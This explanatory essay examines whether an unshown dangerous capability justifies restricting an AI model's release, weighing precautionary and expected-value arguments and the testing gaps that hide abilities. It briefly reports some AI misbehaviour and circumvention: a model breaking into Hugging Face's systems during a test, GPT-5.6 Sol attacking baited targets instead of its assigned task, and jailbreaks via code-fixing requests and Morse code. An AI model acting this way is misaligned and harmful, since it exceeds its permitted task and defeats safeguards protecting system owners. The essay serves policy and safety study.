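# Potentiality reasoning in AI model release decisions and the symmetry objection

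## Background: releasing, restricting and withholding a model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The level in question is one at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI did not claim to have seen Astra do this. It had a few days of internal test results and the judgment of experts, and on that basis it tightened security around the model and paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of the new rules. (Further testing soon convinced the company that Astra did have the ability.)

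Other developers have acted on the same kind of uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. People disagree about whether a company should restrict a model on such grounds.

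### Weights and the range of release choices

For practical purposes, an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that runs it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines weights as the values that determine how the model turns an input (such as a description of an image) into an output (the image itself). Training adjusts these values repeatedly until the model does better at its training tasks. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing. According to the same paper, weights files in 2023 were usually under 256 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

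A release decision mostly determines who holds the weights and who may send the model requests. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later authors divide the range slightly differently. Four positions on this range matter most here: internal use only, access for selected partners, hosted access and open weights.

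With internal use, only the developer's staff run the model. The developer can retrain it, delete it or release it later, so nearly every choice stays open. But a model can do damage before it is released. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model played a key role and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. Deactivating the model prevented a repeat but could not undo the break-in. Thieves might also take the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers.

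Some people also doubt that secrecy is the cautious option. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes much further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), proposing that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the original model for at least 90 days.

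A developer can instead give the model to selected partners. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only on September 1, 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The developer knows who each user is and can end or widen the arrangement, but it cannot take back what the partners have already learned or made with the model.

Hosted access opens the model to customers in general, but the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Customers use the model through a chat application or through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests. The developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards for everyone at once, close accounts or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos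 5, for all customers on the same day that it received a government order. It restored customer access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The company was able to reverse the release, but the interruption harmed people who relied on the models and did not affect text or code that users had already generated.

It could have done neither with open weights, which anyone can download. Seger and colleagues write that this kind of release has no "undo" function. Websites can take the files down, which hinders casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw has a reason not to. Users can also remove safeguards. When Seger and colleagues wrote, deleting one line of code disabled the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

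The same freedom is what makes open weights valuable. People without a large budget can study the model, adapt it to their own needs and run it on their own machines, so that sensitive data never leaves them. (Many people call such models "open source," but developers often keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licenses.)

A developer can move along this range in steps, giving the model to progressively larger groups and looking for problems each time. Bengio and colleagues call this staged release. However, the developer does not always control the steps. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers it had approved case by case, and about a week later the weights leaked onto the internet. Giving weights to selected partners is therefore riskier than letting them use a hosted model.

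### Who decides

In the United States, the developer usually decides whether to release, restrict or withhold a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

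The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finished the details by early August but kept them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what standard the reviewers apply.

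Ten days after the order, the government went beyond voluntary measures and used export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off. Two weeks later, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said it hoped this would not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

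Leading companies have since accepted some outside scrutiny of their procedures. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, they promised in a joint commitment with the White House to hire external auditors and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, had already argued that decisions to hold research back need a legitimate process, partly so that laboratories cannot use the fear of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. They also warned that restriction can concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations.

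### Capability, propensity and harm

People who call a model dangerous may mean its capabilities, its propensities or the harm that results. Capabilities are the tasks a model can perform, and how well, under particular conditions. Propensities are its tendencies to behave in one way rather than another. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes the contrast as the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Harm is the damage that follows in the world.

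*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives a harmless example of the difference between capability and propensity. A model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A strongly risk-averse model will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500. Both will miss the $30 gamble, which is the best option, even if they can do the arithmetic. More capability generally helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for it. In the paper's experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behavior better than either did alone.

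In security, a model's capability and its propensity to cause harm can also vary separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorized action by the model as separate risks that need separate protections. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack baited targets in the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the targets in 56% of trials. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. The models might behave differently outside the test, but the result shows that a more capable model need not have a worse propensity.

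The harm a model causes depends on many things outside the model, including who gets access, what they want, and how well their targets can defend themselves. If a model finds a serious flaw in a program and its maintainers fix it before anyone else notices, the model has shown a real capability without causing harm.

A restriction can rest on a mere possibility at any of these levels. A developer may not know whether its model can break into a hardened system. It may know that the model can, but not whether it would ever do so uninstructed. Or the model's ability may be obvious, but not how people will use it. In 2019, for example, GPT-2, an early text generator, could clearly write passable English, but OpenAI held back the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications."

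### Three senses of "not yet shown"

A demonstrated capability is something observers have seen a model do under stated conditions. A capability can be "not yet shown" for three reasons.

Testers may have missed an ability that the model already has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried." Having the capability is competence, and showing it is performance, which is all that a test observes. Suppose a tester asks a model to multiply two long numbers and insists on an immediate answer, and the model gets it wrong. A second tester lets the same model write out its working first, and it gets the answer right.

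A model may also gain an ability only after release, when users add something to it. A model that writes poorly in a minority language may write it well once speakers have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on extra material. Giving a model a calculator or a search engine can have a similar effect without any training. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, but O'Brien reports that the company acknowledged unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. A developer can inspect the material that customers train on if it offers fine-tuning through its own servers, but not if it releases the model's weights openly.

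Finally, the model may lack the ability altogether, while people expect it to appear in a successor or in a wider system that includes the model. An assistant that manages one person's calendar cannot set a date for a meeting of ten people. If all ten have assistants that can exchange messages, the assistants can set the date together, though none of them has improved. Similarly, a company whose model reads only text may start designing a voice service because it expects the next version to understand speech. OpenAI prepared in this way for a more serious ability in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards for biology as its models approached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires more protection.

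These differences affect what a restriction could achieve. Better testing may uncover an ability that earlier tests missed. Testing is a weaker guide to what other people will build onto a model over several years, and no test of today's model can show what its successor will do. Anyone who wants to restrict today's model because of a future one also needs the premise that the restriction would affect the future model.

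### Dual use

Many abilities that worry developers are also ones they want in their models. A technology is dual-use when the same ability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The standard example in current AI is finding flaws in software.

Defenders and attackers do the same work on a flaw that lets an outsider take control of a computer. Both have to read the code, notice the mistake and often write a small working attack, known as an exploit, to confirm that the mistake is serious. The only difference is that the defender then tells the program's maintainers, while the attacker uses the exploit on somebody. During testing, Astra found and exploited two zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that the maintainers did not yet know about. OpenAI began reporting both to the maintainers, but an attacker could have used the same discoveries to start an attack.

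Defenders and attackers both use the ability to find flaws in code, so it is hard to forbid the bad use without also forbidding the good one. The government's order against Fable 5 seems to have followed a report that someone had got around the model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that defenders make such requests every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the difficulty does not depend on its account, because a request to find and fix a flaw can look the same whether it comes from the owner of the code or from a thief.

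Is the possibility that a model could do something dangerous enough to justify withholding it when nobody has shown that it can? If so, why doesn't the possibility that it could do unexpected good count just as strongly in favor of releasing it?

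## The argument from potential and the objection that it cuts both ways

People who want to restrict a model before anyone has shown it to be dangerous usually cite "precaution" or an ability that tests "cannot rule out." Philosophers have argued for much longer about what mere potential can justify, mostly in debates over abortion, and several of their arguments also apply to AI.

### The argument in steps

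Potentiality reasoning means arguing for a restriction now from what a model might be able to do or enable, before anyone has shown this. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model might have, or might later gain, a dangerous capability that nobody has yet observed.
2. If it does, letting people use the model freely would make serious harm more likely.
3. Restricting the model now would prevent some of that harm.
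4. If a restriction would prevent some possible serious harm, that is reason enough to impose it.

Conclusion: the developer should restrict the model now.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits this pattern fairly well. It could not rule out that Astra could break into well-defended systems by itself (premise 1). That ability would be very harmful in the wrong hands (premise 2), and tighter security would make the model harder to steal or misuse (premise 3). But OpenAI didn't need such a sweeping version of premise 4. It could have held only that these particular precautions were a small burden compared with the danger.

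Critics of a restriction may dispute any of the premises on factual grounds. Someone who thinks the feared ability is far-fetched denies premise 1. Anthropic disputed premise 2 when it replied that other public models could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. If so, people with bad intentions lost little when Fable 5 went offline. A critic of premise 3 might point out that a model can do damage while it is still inside the company.

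The symmetry objection challenges premise 4, and a person could raise it while accepting every factual claim in the argument. It holds that a model's potential for benefit matches its potential for harm, so potential alone cannot justify a restriction. Suppose the model might have an undiscovered ability to spot early signs of cancer in routine blood tests. Letting doctors use it would then make patients more likely to survive, and a restriction would prevent some of that benefit. If a possible great benefit is reason enough to release a model, the developer should release it. This argument has the same form as the original but the opposite conclusion. Nobody can act on both, so anyone who accepts premise 4 for harms but rejects the matching premise for benefits has to explain the difference.

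Critics state the objection in at least three ways: that potential is not actuality, that every possible harm has a matching possible benefit, and that precaution forbids withholding a model as much as releasing it. These are separate claims, and some are much stronger than others.

### Potential is not actuality

Opponents of abortion sometimes argue that a fetus has a right to life because it is a potential person. The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered with what he called "the logical point about potentiality," which Pereira Daoud, Dondorp and colleagues (2023), in *Potentiality switches and epistemic uncertainty*, explain as follows: nothing follows about the moral status an embryo has today from the fact that it might turn into a being whose status nobody disputes. Feinberg and Stanley Benn illustrated the point with a potential president. At the age of six Jimmy Carter was a potential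 president of the United States, but, as Abort73's *Answering a More Sophisticated Defense of Abortion* retells the example, he had no right to command the army. Peter Singer made the same point with Prince Charles, who was a potential king without a king's rights. (Charles became king in 2022 and acquired those rights then, not earlier.)

In the AI version of this objection, a model that might be able to break into computers has not broken into any, so its developer should treat it like any other model.

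Manninen (2007), in *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential*, offers a reply that works better for AI than for abortion. The examples of the president and the king involve powers that a person can have only by holding the office, but other claims have no such requirement. Healthy people are only potentially ill, yet Manninen argues that they have a right to health insurance now, because going without it would already be bad for them. Restricting a model is more like buying insurance than taking office. It would be unfair to fine a developer for a break-in that its model never carried out, since a fine presupposes an offense, but a precaution can be justified before any harm occurs, as when people install smoke alarms in houses that have never caught fire.

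"Potential is not actuality" is therefore a good reply to anyone who treats an untested model as if it had been found to cause harm, but it does not show that people should ignore the risk. It also usefully raises the question of what "potential" means. Pereira Daoud and colleagues distinguish mere possibility, probability, and "active" potential, an inbuilt tendency to develop in a certain direction. Manninen points out that in the loosest sense a kitten is a potential fur coat. The philosopher John Harris used this looseness against the argument about embryos, noting that an unfertilized egg and a sperm will also become a human being if the right things happen to them.

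In the same loose sense, every AI model is potentially dangerous, including ones that people have used harmlessly for years. Premise 1 would then be true of every model and could not help a developer choose which ones to restrict. The "active" sense doesn't fit AI models well either, because a file of weights does not mature if left alone. Somebody has to prompt it, retrain it or connect it to tools. A person who wants to restrict one model and not another needs to say how likely each is to cause harm.

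### Beethoven and the tyrant

A well-known story against abortion describes a pregnant woman in a poor and sickly family and asks whether she should end the pregnancy. Anyone who says yes is told that they have just killed Beethoven. (Details vary, and Piippo (2010) notes that the claim that Beethoven's father had syphilis is false.) The biologist Peter Medawar and his wife Jean replied that abstaining from sex deprives the world of a Beethoven just as effectively. Others reply that the child might equally have grown up to be Hitler.

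Both examples depend on hindsight. Nobody deciding about a pregnancy knows who the child will become, so the story shows only that something wonderful might follow, and the reply about Hitler adds that something terrible might too. People reason in much the same way when they argue about an AI model by imagining the cure it might discover or the plague it might help create.

Michael Tooley's "moral symmetry principle," from the same debate, is a different claim. Tooley argued that, other things being equal, stopping a process before it produces some result is morally no worse than deliberately not starting it. The principle compares two ways of preventing the same outcome, rather than good outcomes with bad ones.

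Do the wonderful and terrible possibilities cancel? Hilary Greaves examines a similar question in *Cluelessness*, a philosophy paper about how to choose when most of an act's consequences are unforeseeable. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. By delaying other people a few seconds, you will probably change which children are later conceived, and one of them might become a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But walking past her could lead to such a dictator in exactly the same way, and you have no reason to think either outcome more likely. You should therefore give them equal probability, which means the possible dictator makes no difference to whether helping or walking past has the higher expected value.

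The real consequences of your two choices probably won't even out, though. If a person steps left or right after each coin flip, their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of flips. In the same way, one choice will probably turn out much better than the other. You can't tell which, so the unforeseeable effects give you no reason to choose either.

Greaves defends a narrower kind of cancellation than the symmetry objection requires. In the example of the old lady, the same outcome (a dictator) is equally likely whichever choice you make. The Beethoven dispute instead pairs two different outcomes of the same choice. A brilliant composer and a tyrant cancel only if they are equally likely and equally important, and nothing in the story supports that.

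Some effects of releasing a model have exact counterparts. Announcing the model on a Tuesday will change who is late for dinner, and perhaps who is born, but so will announcing it on Wednesday. If the effect is that a thief uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the counterpart is a story in which withholding the model enables the break-in. Someone could invent such a story, but it would be much less plausible.

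The principle of indifference tells people to give equal probability to possibilities when they have no evidence favoring any of them. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the probability they get from the principle depends on how they list the possibilities. The chance of danger is a half if the list is "dangerous" and "not dangerous," but a third if it is "dangerous," "unexpectedly beneficial" and "ordinary." Greaves thinks that some restricted form of the principle must be right, because medical statistics and everyday reasoning about coins rely on it, but concedes that nobody has worked out exactly what the restrictions are.

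In any case, Greaves argues, the principle does not apply when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Charities that distribute bednets against malaria save children's lives, and they also affect the future size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. These arguments are not mirror images, so being unsure about them is no reason to assign each side exactly 50%. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 reply, disputes the line between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

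Most decisions about releasing a capable model look like the bednet case. There are specific reasons to think that a model that finds software flaws would help attackers, and different specific reasons to think that it would help defenders. A developer therefore cannot assume that the two sets of reasons cancel out, or that the danger outweighs the benefit.

### Comparing expected values

The simplest way to set the two kinds of potential side by side is to multiply each by its probability. Let *B* be the size of a possible benefit and *b* the amount by which releasing the model raises its probability. Let *H* be the size of a possible harm and *h* the amount by which releasing the model raises the probability of that. Leaving everything else aside, the expected value of releasing the model instead of withholding it is:

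(*b* × *B*) − (*h* × *H*)

Releasing a model is better on average if the expected benefits of release exceed its expected harms, and withholding it is better if the harms are greater. Benefits and harms count only to the extent that release changes their probability, so a harm that would happen anyway adds nothing to the case against release.

Suppose that releasing a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people and a 1 in 100 chance of a discovery that saves 500. The expected harm is 10 deaths and the expected benefit is 5 lives saved, so the developer should withhold the model. If the chance of the discovery is 1 in 20, the expected benefit rises to 25 lives and the developer should release it. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected benefit is 10 lives, which equals the expected harm. Both the harm and the benefit are possible in all three cases, so knowing that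 they are possible does not tell the developer whether to release the model.

Even if the unknown harms and benefits of a model cancel exactly, that alone doesn't support release, because the developer still has to weigh the known ones. These will often favor release, since companies rarely build models with no known use. But if testers have already seen a model do something dangerous, there could still be a case for restricting it.

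Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* explains why probabilities matter. If one new pesticide has a 90% chance of causing cancer and another has a 40% chance, someone who assumes the worst until there is proof of safety would mistakenly treat them identically. Tomasik nevertheless thinks that expected values favor great caution with fundamentally new technologies. If such a technology works, people can enjoy it for a very long time, so they lose little by going slowly, while the harm from a serious mistake might never end. The weak point is the claim that people lose little by waiting. Someone who is ill today may disagree, and, as Tomasik acknowledges, less scrupulous developers may get ahead in the meantime.

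Nobody knows these probabilities. In the first example, the chance of disaster might be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which puts the expected harm between 1 death and 100. The expected benefit of 5 lives justifies release at the low end of that range but not at the high end. Greaves considers the idea that a reasonable person in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of picking one. The formula can't settle the matter for that person, but it does show that the two sides would have to argue about the probabilities.

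### Precaution that forbids everything

The precautionary principle holds that people should guard against serious threats without waiting for proof. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued in 1998, contains a strong version. It calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

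Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, though not to the weak ones. The strong version requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones, and a ban on nuclear power removes one danger but probably means burning more coal.

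Sunstein also gives the example of a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But spending money on regulation leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. On the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, society loses one life for every $7 million of regulatory cost, which would mean up to 30 deaths from the arsenic rule. Sunstein does not vouch for that estimate, but the strong principle requires only a reasonable possibility of harm. An official who must avoid every possible loss of life therefore can't keep the old limit or adopt the new one.

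Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion from a medical case. They were answering Walter Glannon, who had urged a pause before developing life-extending treatments, partly because a gene that causes sickle cell disease also protects against malaria. Harris and Holm replied that thousands of people would die of sickle cell disease during the pause. They called this the paradox of precaution, because the pause causes the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

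They also argue that a strict precautionary rule would stop people from finding out whether a danger is real. Before anyone had grown a genetically modified plant, nobody could be sure that such plants were safe. A rule against any activity that might cause serious harm would have ruled out commercial planting, then the field trials that might have shown whether planting was safe, then the laboratory work needed for the trials. An AI developer who followed the same rule could not train a new model in order to test it. Harris and Holm suspect that people find such rules attractive because they confuse what could really happen with what is only logically possible, such as a pig flying.

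The philosopher Neil Manson criticizes the most extreme rule of this kind, under which the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to ban it. Manson calls it the catastrophe principle and, according to Zhao in *Final paper for PHIL321*, finds it self-defeating. The rule would also forbid the ban, since anyone with enough imagination can describe how the ban might lead to a catastrophe. For example, a banned model might have warned of the next pandemic.

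These arguments succeed against premise 4 as it stands. If any possible serious harm is reason enough to act, the possible harms of a restriction are reason enough not to impose it. This is the strongest form of the symmetry objection because it requires only that benefits and harms both be possible, not that they be equal. For the same reason, it defeats only rules that rely on possibility alone. Sunstein would accept a version of precaution that pays careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weighs the risks on each side.

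### Narrower kinds of precaution

Defenders of precaution say that critics have attacked a rule hardly anyone holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* surveys their replies, including that most advocates want proof of safety to a reasonable standard, not absolute proof, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Asbestos damaged people's lungs while officials waited for conclusive evidence. That's a fair answer to the charge of universal paralysis, but it doesn't show which risk will usually be greater, since the history of slow drug approvals supports the opposite of early restriction. The argument about paradox also continues, with Holm maintaining in *Reply to Sandin* that precaution leads to paralysis even when people consider the context of each decision.

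Stephen Gardiner responds by limiting precaution to a particular kind of case. He starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that withholding a model changes nothing (0), while releasing it leads either to a loss of 100 or to a gain of 150. Someone using maximin withholds the model, because 0 is better than −100, and would do the same if the possible gain were 15,000. This seems far too cautious as a general policy. An alternative is minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option with the smallest possible regret in the worst case, where regret is how much better another choice would have turned out. Releasing the model risks a regret of 100 and withholding it risks a regret of 150, so someone using this rule releases it.

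Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes; the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option's guaranteed minimum; the other options have outcomes that they could not accept; and the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

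The second condition matters most for AI. If a model's main benefit is slightly funnier birthday poems, people can easily do without it, and maximin is reasonable if releasing it could realistically cause a catastrophe. If it might find treatments for common diseases, people will care a great deal about the gains, and Gardiner's principle no longer applies. The principle therefore breaks the symmetry only where the lost benefits are not very important. Other philosophers question its foundations. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that it captures our intuitions about precaution, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a wish to avoid risk justifies worst-case reasoning better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

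Daniel Steel keeps precaution general but requires it to be proportionate. On Steel's account, a usable principle must specify a harm, how much evidence of that harm is enough, and what precaution to take. The principle must be consistent, meaning that it doesn't also recommend against the precaution it recommends. The precaution must also be efficient, meaning that it is the least costly one that passes the consistency test.

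Steel's consistency test directly answers Sunstein's objection. Suppose a company's rule is to withhold any model that might possibly contribute to a thousand deaths. Withholding a medically useful model might do the same, so the rule's reasoning also counts against withholding it, and the rule fails the test. The company could require more evidence, such as tests in which the model completes most of the steps of a deadly attack. If it has that evidence, and no comparable evidence that withholding would kill people, the rule supports only withholding. With different evidence, the consistency test could rule out withholding instead.

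A principle with a threshold has a further problem, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises in a commentary on AI and human survival. If a government acts only when a decision carries at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and each new model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, no single release reaches the threshold. But a hundred releases together carry a risk of about 1 in 100, ten times the threshold. The government's decision therefore depends on whether it considers one release or the whole series, and Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle does not specify which to consider. Someone comparing expected values is less prone to this problem, since the benefits of a hundred releases also add up. But they could still go wrong if the harms compound, for example because each new model makes hospitals and banks more dependent on the same fragile systems.

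### The objection in AI policy

In AI policy debates, people who stress the lost benefits often favor "permissionless innovation," letting developers go ahead by default and dealing with problems as they arise. Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer argued for this approach in 2018 in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. They wrote that people easily imagine new technologies going wrong but find it harder to picture the best cases, or to notice patients who die waiting for a drug. Their main example was driverless cars, for which they cited a model where a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400.

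Those figures depend on driverless cars preventing a large share of crashes, which was still a forecast in 2018, so O'Sullivan and Thierer were also reasoning from potential, in favor of deployment. They claimed that the benefits of most uses of AI are far larger than the harms, not that the two are equal, and they allowed for tighter control of exceptions such as "killer robots." Their claim needs evidence for each kind of use.

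Tokson (2024), by contrast, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments should regulate in earnest instead of waiting to see what happens. Critics had said that governments should not act on catastrophic risks from AI because nobody can calculate them. Tokson, a law professor, replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could only estimate, such as pandemics, and that maximin is a sensible strategy when a technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe. He called a bill then before California's governor, which would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, "a small step in the right direction."

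Tokson's reply rebuts the claim that uncertainty alone rules out regulation, but his case for maximin is harder to sustain. He concedes that regulation might be unjustified if its uncertain harm to innovation probably outweighs the uncertain harms of AI. But a person who strictly follows maximin doesn't weigh probable harms against each other. They compare only the worst case for each option, including regulation. Given his concession, Tokson and the advocates of permissionless innovation disagree mainly about how large and how likely the effects are.

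Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's criticism to AI directly. Restricting AI could prevent catastrophe but also medical advances, and the project concludes that there is too little agreement on the facts to judge which would be worse. That may be true of AI development as a whole, but a company considering one proposed restriction on one model has a narrower question to answer and often better information.

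### Where the symmetry can break

A possible benefit and a possible harm may not be symmetrical for four main reasons, none of which automatically favors caution. People may have better evidence for one than for the other. Mistakenly releasing a model may be easier or harder to reverse than mistakenly withholding it. The effects may differ in size or fall on different people. And the developer may be able to block harmful uses while keeping good ones.

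| Difference | How it can favor restriction | How it can favor release |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Testers have seen the model do most of a dangerous task, while its special benefits are guesswork. | Hospitals have measured the model's benefits, while the danger is guesswork. |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall open weights after a mistake. | The developer can switch off hosted access, but nobody can revive a patient who died waiting. |
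| Size and distribution | A rare failure could kill many people who never used the model. | Many people with few alternatives would benefit, and the feared misuse is minor. |
| Selective blocking | A few vetted users can produce most of the benefit, so keeping the model from everyone else costs little. | The developer can block the harmful use and leave the rest of the model available. |

These differences can favor opposite decisions about the same model. A company might have good evidence that a model helps doctors and no evidence that it helps attackers, which favors release. But if the company publishes the weights, it cannot take them back if the evidence changes.

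## Evidence for a capability that tests have not shown

Anyone who compares the expected benefits and harms of a release needs a rough estimate of how likely the model is to have a dangerous ability. Test results can help with that estimate even if the model did not show the ability in the tests.

Suppose testers give a new model 100 hacking tasks and it solves 20. Their setup was basic, and a better one usually added about 15 tasks with earlier models, so they estimate that the model could already solve 35. Users also tend to find improvements after a release. If these typically add another 15 tasks in the first year, the estimate rises to 50, which the developer can compare with the level it considers dangerous. Nobody has seen the model solve 50 tasks, so this is only a potential capability. But a critic can check each step of the estimate, which isn't possible with a bare claim that the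 model "might" be dangerous.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out an ability that it has. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a model's performance depends partly on its user's skill, which makes it particularly hard to be sure that an ability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently provided instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, a flaw that nobody discovered until after its release.

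Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as giving the model internet access, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticize one another. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a particular test and what it could achieve with better elicitation. In a 2024 protocol, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was already advising testers to allow for this gap.

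A test can miss much of what a model can do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), the model solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%, nearly twice as many.

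Testers can also stop a model too early. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and testers usually limit the number of tokens per attempt to save money. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six leading models, in one case by a factor of more than 600, and let the models submit new answers repeatedly. They made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether the answers were right and five without. Averaged across the models, the higher limits had very different effects on different tests:

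| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
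| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without. Hackers often get that kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack has let them into a system.

McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models AISI ran on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which an attacker could easily afford. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. AISI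 points out that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might therefore reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

More elaborate software doesn't always help, though. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding hand-designed structure, such as separate planning and working roles, to a capable coding model helped little and often hurt performance. The study attributes this to developers now training models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. But in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a slight change to a model's instructions raised its average score in all four versions of one test, though it had small, mixed effects on another. Testers therefore have to measure the gap for each model and skill rather than add a standard allowance to every score.

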